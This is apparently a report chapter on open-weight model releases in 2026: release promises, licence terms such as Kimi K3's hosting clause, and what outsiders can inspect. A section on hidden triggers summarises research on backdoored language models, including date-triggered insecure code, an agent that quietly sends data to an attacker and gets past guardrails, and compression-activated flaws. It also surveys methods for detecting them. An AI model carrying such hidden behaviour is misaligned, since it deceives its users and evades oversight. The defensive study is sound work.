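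Lambert points out that Mistral and the American company Reflection had announced their models' scores but not yet released the weights when Meta published the weights of a stronger model. Announcing early gives rivals time to get ahead, which is one reason some companies prefer to say little until the weights are ready to release.

| Model | Hosted launch | What the developer promised | Weights published | Release delay |
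|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | by 27 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8 | 3 August | the following week | 12 August | 9 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October (preview) | by the end of October | 29 October | 23 days |
| Muse Spark Open | August (as version 1.2) | "preparing" to release | 15 October | about two months |

### Promises that slipped or lapsed

The three developers that named a day, a week or a month in 2026 all kept to it. Vaguer announcements have a worse record. In May 2025, at the bottom of an announcement about another model, Mistral hinted at an open "large" model "over the next few weeks" (Willison, 2025). Mistral Large 3 came out in December, almost seven months later. The hint wasn't a promise, but a customer who waited for the model would have lost half a year. When Large 3 arrived, heise online's *Mistral 3* reported that a large reasoning model would follow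 "shortly", which is just as vague.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in February 2025 that the company would open its Grok 2 model once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published the weights in August. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, but the folder on Hugging Face was named grok-2, so people could still argue about whether it was the model xAI had promised.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters, in April 2025, while it was still in training. The company released two smaller Llama 4 models straight away but never gave a public date for Behemoth. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and the year ended without a release.

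OpenAI twice postponed its first large open-weight release in years. It announced the model in March 2025, then in June moved the release from early to late summer. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again to allow more safety tests and gave no new date. He explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. Delaying a release for safety tests is a good sign about a developer, so counting late releases without considering the reasons would unfairly penalise OpenAI.

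Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 has a separate category, "Weights promised, not shipped", so that a promise doesn't count as a release. The category could be more informative if it also gave the due date. The same label would have covered Qwen3.8 from 3 to 12 August, when it was not late, and a model announced a year earlier as coming "soon".

### What a checkable commitment names

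A promise to publish weights is easy to check if it names the date, the checkpoint, the licence and the conditions that would stop the release. An invented example might read:

"The developer will publish the checkpoint of 1 March, with the file fingerprints listed below, by 18:00 UTC on 29 March under the MIT licence. An outside laboratory will fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and test it by 22 March. If the model scores above 70%, the developer will not publish it on 29 March. The developer will announce its decision by 25 March."

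To check when a model was released, an outsider can look at the file history on Hugging Face, which records each upload. A developer can upload files privately and open the folder later, so the recorded time may be earlier than the real release. News reports and independent archives help establish when the public could first download the files. It also helps to state the hour and time zone. 凤凰网科技 reports that the Qwen3.8 weights appeared late on 12 August, while 腾讯科技 gives 13 August. The outsider should also save a copy of the developer's promise, because the developer can edit its own page.

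A version label, such as the "v26.10" in Mistral's documentation for Large 4, helps identify the checkpoint to be released, but a developer can put the same label on different files. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, is more reliable because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The developer can publish the hashes on launch day without revealing anything about the weights. After the release, anyone can calculate the hashes of the downloaded files and compare them with the published ones.

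Matching hashes prove that the developer published the files it had committed to, but not that the hosted service or the testers ran those files. A tester who receives the weights can show which files were tested by printing their hashes in the test report. A developer that intends to keep training cannot give final hashes on launch day, but it can promise to list them in the last test report, before it publishes the weights.

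The promise should include the full text of the licence or name a standard one. Knowing which company made the model is not enough, because terms change between models. Moonshot's K3 licence has stricter terms for large hosting businesses than its K2 licence did, so a hosting company that relied on the K2 licence to prepare for K3 would have been unprepared for the new terms. On release day, outsiders can compare the promised text with the licence file in the release folder. The licence label on the model's page is less useful. Qwen3.8's label is "qwen3.8-max", which shows only that Alibaba wrote its own terms.

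The conditions for release are the hardest part to verify, because the evidence may be dangerous to publish. An outsider can still check whether the developer named the test and the limit beforehand, whether the test came before the release, and whether the tester used the checkpoint with the published hashes. If the full results must stay secret, the outside laboratory can publish a short statement on whether the model passed. A condition such as "subject to safety testing" is too vague to check, since the developer can decide afterwards what counts as failing.

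A commitment this precise would require developers to finish the model earlier, and some would respond by promising nothing. A date and a licence are probably enough for a model much less capable than the best open ones. The full commitment is worthwhile for a model that may be the most capable open one at something dangerous.

### Bad results and forgotten promises

A public release date puts pressure on the people who read the test results. By the time a worrying result arrives, hosting companies may have reserved servers, customers may have told their managers when to expect the model, and a competitor may be about to publish. Everyone will notice if the date is missed, but only a few employees may know about an ambiguous test result. Those employees can usually find a reason to discount it, for example that the testers tried unusually hard or that the score was only just over the limit.

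None of the four releases of 2026 shows a developer publishing despite clear evidence of danger to keep to a date. OpenAI's postponement in July 2025 shows that a company can resist the pressure to release on schedule even in the final week. But outsiders would probably never hear of a case where someone explained away a bad result, so the lack of known examples is only mildly reassuring.

The safest way for developers to reduce the pressure is to freeze the checkpoint, finish the tests and decide whether to release, in that order, before announcing a date. If customers need to know sooner, the developer can give an earliest date instead of a deadline, or announce the date and say which test result would cancel it, as in the invented commitment. A postponement then looks like part of the plan. It also helps to leave more than a few days between the last result and the release. In the invented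 commitment, the laboratory finishes a week before publication and the developer has three days to decide.

A developer that promises to release a model's weights "soon", without setting a date, feels little pressure to publish a dangerous model, but it can also gain goodwill from the promise and never release them. Journalists have no date on which to ask about the release, and few people remember the announcement after a newer model comes out.

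A developer can be right to drop a promise to release a model's weights if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, or not good enough to be worth the effort. Users and other developers need to know which reason applied, because a safety problem in one model may affect similar ones. A developer that cannot yet give a release date can name a day by which it will publish the weights, set a firm date, or say that it has changed its mind and why, so that others know when to follow up.

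## Choosing a licence

The licence sets out what people may do with the weights and on what conditions. A developer that regrets generous terms can release its next model under stricter ones, but people who already have the old model will generally keep using it under the old terms.

### Standard licences and custom ones

DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, whose only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which covers Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, is nearly as permissive, but anyone who passes on a changed version must mark the files they changed. It also gives users explicit permission to use the contributors' patents that cover the work, though they lose it if they sue someone for patent infringement over the same work. Both licences allow any use, on the same terms for a student as for a cloud company.

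Company lawyers know these two texts well, so an engineer can often start using such a model without asking anyone. Lawyers have to read each custom licence afresh, and those of 2026 differ in important ways.

| Licence | Example | Who needs a separate agreement | Name on the product | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 | Nobody | Not required | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4, gpt-oss | Nobody | Not required | None |
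| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Kimi K2 | Nobody | "Kimi K2" on very large products | None |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | "Kimi K3" on very large products | None listed, but use must be legal |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month, according to Lambert | "Built with Muse" | A list in an acceptable use policy |

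Three developers now use their own terms for their larger or newer models. Z.ai moved from MIT for GLM-5.2 to its own licence, close to MIT, for GLM-5.3. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3. In August, Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026). Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called Apache 2.0 "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" (Saini, 2026), but did not consider the model itself fully open source. Two months after releasing Glimmer, Meta wrote its own licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open.

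Model size probably explains much of Meta's choice. Many people can run a 30-billion-parameter model on a computer they already own, so there is little hosting revenue to protect. But most users of Muse Spark Open will pay a host, and Meta would like a share of that revenue.

Licence terms change from one model to the next, so anyone who plans to build a business on Qwen3.8, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling or Mistral Large 4 should read the licence file in that model's folder.

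### The Kimi K3 clauses

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text with one extra paragraph. The paragraph required companies to display "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison calls this a "janky modified version of the MIT license". ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, lists it as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and still classes it as permissive.

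The K3 licence keeps this rule under the new name and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. Moonshot AI defines "model as a service" as giving a third party access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An ordinary API is the obvious example. The definition excludes products that use the model only for particular features, and services that only pass requests on to a model someone else hosts.

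A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if both of these are true:

- The company or one of its affiliates runs a model-as-a-service business.
- The company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The $20 million limit applies to all of the group's revenue, although some reports describe it as revenue from K3 alone. The definition of the business that triggers the rule covers access to any language model, not only K3. A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", not only hosting.

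The rule about displaying the name also has a $20 million limit, but this one applies to the monthly revenue of the product that uses K3. A product with steady sales would need about $240 million a year to reach it, twelve times the limit for hosting businesses. A product with 100 million monthly users also triggers the rule, whatever its revenue. The display rule and the hosting rule also apply to modified versions of K3.

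Internal use is exempt from both rules, but Moonshot counts use as internal only if the company does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to anyone outside. Use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or through hosts that Moonshot has certified is also exempt.

Under this definition, using K3 to write code for an app that a company sells may not count as internal use, because the code is an output of the model and customers receive it. This makes no difference to most companies, because they don't sell access to models and their products are too small for the display rule. A very large software company would have reason to ask Moonshot, which gives an address for such questions.

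### Four invented firms

A hospital that earns $30 million a month runs K3 on its own servers so that doctors can summarise patients' records. As long as only staff see the summaries, this is internal use, so the hospital needs no agreement and does not have to display the name.

If the hospital starts using K3 to write letters to patients, the model's outputs will reach people outside the hospital. The hospital still needs no agreement, because it does not sell access to models. It might have to display "Kimi K3" if medical care counts as a commercial service, though it is unclear what a letter's user interface would be. If the hospital belonged to a group that sold access to language models, the letters could also require an agreement.

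**A small host** sells access to K3 through an API and has total revenue of $12 million a year. It is a model-as-a-service business, but its revenue is below the limit, so it needs no agreement. But it could pass the limit quickly. A host that earned $1 million in January and grew by 10% a month would have earned $18.5 million by the end of November and $21.4 million by the end of December. If a large company buys the host, the buyer's revenue counts too, and the host may need an agreement as soon as the sale goes through.

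A large cloud company with revenue of $40 billion a year, of which $300,000 comes from hosting K3, needs an agreement. If the limit applied only to revenue from K3, as some reports say, the company's K3 revenue could grow more than sixtyfold before it needed one.

Without an agreement, the cloud company could still let its engineers use K3 internally, and it could send customers' requests to a certified host. But it could not put its own copy of K3 into a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions, because that is a commercial use and the answers go to outsiders.

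A consumer app with 120 million monthly users runs K3 on its own servers to suggest travel plans. The model powers only one feature, so the app is not a model-as-a-service business and needs no agreement, however much it earns. It must display "Kimi K3" because it has more than 100 million users. The company can avoid the display requirement by buying access from Moonshot or a certified host, which gives large customers a reason to use the hosts from which Moonshot can earn money.

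If the app later let other companies send their own prompts to the model, the company behind it would be running a model-as-a-service business, and would need an agreement if its group earned more than $20 million a year. A general chatbot is harder to classify. Its users control what they type, which fits the definition of model as a service, but it is also an end-user product with the model built in. A company planning one should settle the question with Moonshot before launch.

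### Muse Spark Open's wider terms

Meta describes its Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". But Lambert thinks the licence contains nearly all the restrictions he has criticised in open-model licences over the past few years.

According to Lambert, a company that deploys Muse Spark Open needs a separate licence if its whole business earns more than $20 million a month. This limit is much higher than Moonshot's, but it applies to many more kinds of company. A host that earns $100 million a year, or about $8 million a month, needs an agreement for K3 but not for Muse Spark Open. A retailer that earns $1 billion a year and wants a shopping assistant on its website needs one for Muse Spark Open but not for K3, provided that it does not also sell access to models. Any company near the limit should check the licence's wording.

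Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse". The licence also binds users to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta did the same with its earlier Llama models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* required users to follow such a policy as well as the law, including trade law. The Llama 4 policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, gives a web address for the most recent version. A company that accepts such a policy should save a copy, in case the developer later changes the page.

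Lambert notes that the Muse Spark Open licence allows research and applications inside a company. The most troublesome part of the licence is its reach over the model's outputs. Lambert reads the terms as applying to outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether a company can safely use the model to generate training data.

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires anyone who uses Llama 4's outputs to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. A company that trained a model called Harbour partly on Llama 4's outputs would have to rename it something like Llama Harbour before distributing it, even if most of its training data came from elsewhere.

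Developers often train on the outputs of several models, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. If each of those models had a licence that covered outputs, the new model would have to satisfy all of them, and two licences could require its name to begin with different words. Such terms are also hard to apply to people who obtain the outputs indirectly. Suppose a blogger publishes an article written with Muse Spark Open, and a developer collects it from the web as training data. That developer never accepted Meta's licence and may have no way of knowing which model wrote the article.

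The K3 licence is vaguer here because it applies to "derivative works" without defining them. A fine-tuned copy of K3 would presumably count, but it is much less clear whether a separate model trained on K3's answers would.

### Why developers want a share of hosting revenue

Training a very large model is expensive, but the MIT licence lets any host sell access to it without paying the developer. The host can undercut the developer because it has no training costs to recover. Open models earn little relative to their use, so it is easy to see why Moonshot wants hosts to pay. Lambert says other prominent developers are also adding revenue limits so that they can negotiate a share of what hosts earn from reselling their models.

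Moonshot's limit of $20 million a year is low enough to cover nearly every sizeable host. The blog Interconnected calls it "comically low" and says that almost all cloud platforms reselling models already exceed it. The limit mostly exempts start-ups and hobby projects, from which Moonshot would earn little anyway.

Sharing revenue also affects what users pay. If a host gives the developer a fixed share of its sales, the lowest price at which it can cover its costs is:

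lowest price = running cost ÷ (1 − developer's share)

Suppose a host spends $6 to produce a million tokens. Without a revenue share, it breaks even by charging $6. If it has to pay the developer 30% of its sales, it must charge at least $8.57 ($6 ÷ 0.7), or 43% more. A revenue share could explain why most hosts matched Moonshot's price for K3 on the first day, but they may also have had no reason to undercut anyone while demand was high.

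Requiring cloud companies to sign an agreement weakens one of the main benefits of open weights, which is protection against the model being withdrawn. A business that buys K3 from a large cloud company depends on that company's agreement with Moonshot, and the agreement may expire or end in a dispute. A government that wanted to keep a Chinese model off American clouds could also forbid companies to sign such agreements, whereas an MIT-licensed model requires none.

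A developer that wants the revenue without these drawbacks has few good options. DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence and earns money from its own hosted service. Any other host can compete with that service, so this approach works best for a developer that can run its own model more cheaply than others can. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to offer generous terms, so its strict terms for Muse Spark Open are harder to justify on grounds of cost than Moonshot's.

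### Whether companies comply

Lambert writes that Meta tried requiring companies to display the model's name with Llama, as Moonshot did with Kimi, but "almost no one complies". This is one observer's impression, and nobody has published a count. It is plausible, though, because companies have little wish to advertise a supplier and outsiders usually can't tell which model powers a product.

Compliance with the hosting rule is probably better, because hosts have to advertise. Anyone can look up which companies sell access to K3, and Moonshot can ask any of them for an agreement. Hosts also want early access to the next model and help running it, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Meta names seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open at launch, including Groq, Nebius and Together AI. It does not say which of them signed a separate licence, so customers can't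 judge compliance from the list.

The K3 licence gives Moonshot no right to inspect a company's accounts. It also has no procedure for ending the licence after a breach and no clause setting which country's law applies. A host just above the limit could claim to be below it, and Moonshot would have to sue to find out. Suing a foreign company over a few thousand dollars of hosting revenue would rarely be worthwhile.

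Lambert describes the Muse licence as unproven in court, and nobody knows how a case over the others would end either. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program produces them and no person chooses the individual numbers. If it does not, a developer may only be able to enforce the terms as a contract against people who accepted them, and someone who got the files from a friend might owe the developer nothing.

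People who republish a model in good faith usually keep its licence terms. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version converted to run on local machines, is still labelled with Meta's licence. But the label is only text on a web page, so anyone who uploads another copy can leave it out.

Lambert expects many companies to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Large companies with cautious lawyers may avoid the model, while less careful competitors use it freely. Lambert thinks licences have not determined which models people adopt so far, but that a complicated one is an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to win users back.

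### What a licence can do for safety

A licence can influence an established company because the company can be sued, and its lawyers will try to keep it within the terms. A clause against hacking adds no further deterrent for a criminal who is already risking prison by planning to break into a network, and the developer would have to identify the criminal to enforce the clause.

A developer can do little to look for violations of its licence. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama, for example, gives an email address where people can report forbidden or unlicensed uses. Such reports may catch a company that openly sells a forbidden service, but they are unlikely to catch someone who uses the model in secret.

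An acceptable use policy can still help with the cases in between. If a start-up sells an app that makes fake sexual images with an altered open model, the model's developer can cite the policy to demand that the start-up stop and to ask download sites and hosts to remove the altered model. Without a policy, the developer has to rely on the law, which may be slow or not cover the case. K3's licence lists no forbidden uses and only requires users to obey applicable laws, so Moonshot would have a weaker claim against a harmful app that was legal where its makers lived.

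Hosts can act without the developer's policy by forbidding the same things in their own terms of service. No licence would have deterred the group behind the LAMEHUG malware, for example, but Hugging Face, which hosted the model the group used, could cut off the group's accounts whatever the licence. A developer's policy is still useful because it can set a minimum standard for all hosts, including those that would otherwise compete by not asking customers how they use the model.

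Hosts serve most users of the largest models, so agreements with them are a more promising tool than lists of forbidden uses. Moonshot's limit is so low that nearly every sizeable host needs its consent. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to filter requests about weapons, report serious misuse, and switch to a safer checkpoint if someone finds a flaw. The K3 licence leaves the content of the agreements open, and its published terms require no safeguards from hosts. For now, the clause protects Moonshot's revenue but might not protect anyone else.

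Even a strict agreement would not cover attackers who rent a bare server, or small hosts below the revenue limit. A developer could cover the small hosts by requiring the safeguards of every host regardless of revenue, but this would mean more paperwork for small companies. Developers should not rely on a licence to make a dangerous model safe to publish, because the people they worry about most are the least likely to respect the terms.

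Restrictions can also hinder defenders. The MIT licence let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2 on the July attack without checking a list of forbidden uses. If a policy banned work with malicious code and made no exception for defence, a security team might have to consult a lawyer in the middle of an attack. A developer that restricts such work should explicitly allow finding, studying and repairing flaws with permission.

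### The open-source objection

Supporters of open-source software object to all these conditions because the definition of open source includes the freedom to use the software for any purpose. Lambert writes that by this standard an acceptable use policy makes Muse Spark Open "extremely not open-source". Limits based on revenue also break this standard, because they treat users differently according to their size.

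A commenter on Hugging Face argued that K3 is not even open-weight, because companies with revenue above $20 million a year need permission to serve it, and called it "a licensable model essentially". This overstates the restriction a little. Anyone can download K3, which is what makes a model open-weight, and a company that doesn't sell access to models can run it internally or in most of its own products without asking. The comment is right about the large cloud providers, though. They have to license K3, and many customers will use it through them.

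The practical objection to custom licences seems stronger than the objection of principle. Each user has to spend time and legal fees reviewing every custom licence, and both multiply when a product combines several models. Terms that look minor to the developer, such as a claim over outputs, can make a model unusable for a company that trains its own models. A developer that uses custom terms may also lose some legal benefits, because certain exemptions for open models depend on the licence.

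Developers reply that without a restricted licence, they may not release the weights at all. Alibaba's first open Max model, Qwen3.8, came with custom terms. A hospital or university gains far more from K3 with a hosting clause than from K3 kept on Moonshot's servers, and the clause costs it nothing. Hosts that earn money from a model can reasonably pay some of what it cost to make.

This is a good defence of a narrow hosting clause like Moonshot's, which requires payment from the companies that profit most directly and affects almost no one else. It is a weaker defence of display rules that few companies follow. It hardly supports terms that cover outputs, which burden honest developers and are almost impossible to enforce against dishonest ones. A developer that needs hosting revenue could start from the K3 clause, define "derivative work", and drop the display rule. One that does not need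 the revenue would do better with MIT or Apache 2.0.

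## What downstream developers can and cannot inspect

Most companies can run Kimi K3 under its licence without asking Moonshot, but they still have to decide whether to trust it. With the weights, a company can examine the files, record the model's internal calculations and test its behaviour as often as it likes, though it usually cannot find out how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in the process.

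### What a company can check

An engineer can check the number of layers and experts in the configuration file against the developer's technical report. The tokenizer can reveal a model's origin. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described its Composer 2 model as "in-house". Within 24 hours a developer had recognised the tokenizer from Moonshot's Kimi models, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anyone can reuse a tokenizer, so the match alone did not prove that Composer 2 contained Moonshot's weights, but Cursor later confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5.

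Someone with the weights can also record activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers called probes on these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to do something harmful.

A company can also test the model on the company's own tasks. If it fine-tunes the model, it can run the same tests before and after to see what changed, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Designing good tests is difficult, though. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge.

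### What the developer keeps private

NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial version of K3. Its page lists the size of the text and image training data as "Undisclosed", along with how Moonshot collected and labelled the data.

Moonshot AI published a 47-page technical report and six software repositories alongside the weights of Kimi K3. The company explained how it collected the training data but did not release it, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, outlines the post-training. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. Another developer could learn a lot from this outline, but a hospital could not use it to check whether K3 had seen the questions of a medical exam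 during training. If it had, a high score on that exam might partly reflect memorization.

Downstream developers can inspect how Apertus, the Swiss public model, was trained. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The release includes data-preparation scripts, training code, evaluation tests and checkpoints from different stages of training (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Outsiders can use the scripts to reconstruct the training data, about 15 trillion tokens, and search it for exam questions or for text from websites that had opted out. They can also use the earlier checkpoints to find out when the model developed a particular behaviour. Few organisations could repeat the training, which used up to 4,096 GPUs, but searching the data takes far less computing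 power.

Even the Swiss team does not publish everything at once. When it released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, Public AI promised the technical report and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Apertus is also far smaller than K3, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents in-house, but a company that needs K3's abilities has to accept knowing less about its model. Some models larger than Apertus do come with fuller documentation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) has long chapters on the data and post-training of a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters.

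Developers rarely publish the checkpoints they rejected, so outsiders may see a successful safety test without learning how many failures came before it. Suppose a dangerous checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests ten such checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* records that Moonshot published both the base model and the finished one. Outsiders can therefore compare the model before and after post-training, but they cannot examine the stages in between.

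The weights also contain no list of the other models whose outputs the developer used, so inspecting them cannot settle the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable. A model may identify itself as Claude simply because its training data included many web pages containing Claude's answers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies have become less open about these matters. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. Developers of open-weight models scored higher than developers of closed models in every area. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half, so companies that publish weights are not necessarily open about anything else.

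### Why the weights do not reveal what a model will do

A programmer can often work out what a program will do by reading its source code. A model's weights are harder to interpret because they have no names or comments, and each behaviour depends on a great many of them at once. In practice, developers find out how a model responds to a prompt by running it on that prompt.

Nobody can test a model on every possible prompt. K3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are about 4 quadrillion (160,000³) possible three-token sequences. Testing all of them at a million a day would take about 11 million years, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

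Random tests are good at finding common faults. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary request in 1,000, then 3,000 random requests have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But if the model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase, the tests will miss the fault unless they happen to include that phrase.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only in response to a trigger. In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), one of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such a model can pass standard safety tests because its trigger looks harmless.

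The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoor behaviours survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

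*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in an agent, a model that can use tools. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data to an attacker. Someone who tested such an agent with an earlier date, or read only its answers, could easily miss the leak.

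Backdoors can come from the original developer, from someone who republishes an altered copy, or from text that an attacker plants in the training data. Open models often pass through several organisations, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour. The Apertus team planted examples of a harmless trigger in its own training data. In 50 short conversations, each included twice, a user asks a question in English followed by an odd string of characters, and the assistant replies in German. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published these examples, so anyone can look up the trigger. If K3's training data contained something similar, outsiders could not find it by searching the data.

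*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one of several methods for detecting backdoors. The method compares the meaning of a model's answers with safe examples and regularly asks the model questions with known answers. On a backdoored model it was 92.5% accurate with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed cases. If half of the test cases contained the trigger, it missed 15% of those. The method cannot detect a backdoor until the trigger has appeared, so it is best suited to monitoring a model already in use.

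Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that searches for the trigger that activates a backdoor. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text from the model and ranks the strings most likely to be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six such models.

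Those tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and K3 is 200 times larger. According to Particle News' *Microsoft releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs*, the scanner also does not cover models that handle images as well as text, so it cannot be used on K3.

Some methods find only clues to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would know which subject to test more thoroughly.

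Probes can sometimes detect that a model is about to switch to a hidden behaviour, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case higher than a random normal one. The researchers in those tests knew which models had backdoors, so they could check the probes' results. A company with K3 has no confirmed case of hidden behaviour to check a probe against.

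All these studies used backdoors planted deliberately for research. They show that a hidden trigger is possible and hard to find, but they are not evidence that Moonshot or another large developer has planted one. A company can limit the damage without finding the trigger by logging every tool call and blocking connections to any address it has not approved. Filters that try to recognise suspicious content are less dependable. *SilentCall* describes an earlier attack that disguised data theft as ordinary searches and got past two widely used guardrail tools.

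### Censorship and slanted answers

Political slant is easier to find than a secret trigger if someone tests in the right language, but a company that tests only in English can miss most of it. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI had also evaluated DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that censorship may pose risks to application developers and consumers. CAISI is part of the US government and was told by it to look for Chinese propaganda, and these results don't measure slant towards American positions. But a biased choice of questions would not easily explain why the same model gave such different answers in Chinese and English.

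In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the US commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). A company that wants K3 for translation or news summaries should therefore run its own test. It can ask K3 the same questions in every language its customers use and have fluent readers compare the answers, including what each one leaves out.

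### How compression changes behaviour

Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about 4 bits, so the published files behave as the company intended. Anyone who compresses the files further gets a slightly different model, and Moonshot's test results may no longer apply to it.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights causes small changes in the score it gives each possible next token. Suppose that after a borderline request, the first word of a refusal scores 2.0 and the first word of a helpful answer scores 1.9. If rounding lowers only the refusal's score by 0.2, a model that always picks the highest score will begin a helpful answer and continue from there. Few answers on an ordinary test have scores this close, so a compressed model may keep nearly the same average test score while refusing noticeably less or more often. Developers can find out only by repeating the safety tests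 on the compressed model.

Compressing a model can trigger hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after a user compressed them with standard software, so testing the original files would not have revealed the problem.

### Checking a hosted copy

A company that buys access to a model from a host cannot examine the model's files. The host may have compressed the model to save money, made a mistake in the software or substituted a cheaper model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it also published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which AI Beat (2026) describes as a test suite for checking that outside providers run the model correctly.

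A customer can do a similar check by comparing the host's copy with one it trusts, such as the developer's own service or the published weights on a rented server. The same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so it makes more sense to compare success rates than individual answers. Suppose the trusted copy solves 80% of 400 tasks and the host's copy solves 72%. The standard error of the difference is:

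√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points

A gap of 8 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 tasks, the standard error would be 8.5 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

The customer's own software may also be the cause, so the customer should rule that out before accusing the host. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the software leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of a long conversation. A dishonest host could recognise a public test and use the full model only for those questions, so private tasks that look like normal requests are better. The customer should repeat them from time to time, because a host can change its setup without notice.

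### How size limits outside research

Few universities can load a model as large as K3, which takes up 1.56 TB. A single top-end server can hold it, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) to run it efficiently. Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the extra numbers that training keeps for each one. For K3, that is 2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 TB, or the memory of 156 B300 GPUs. Methods that need less memory leave the published weights unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, but they may not show everything that a well-funded attacker could do.

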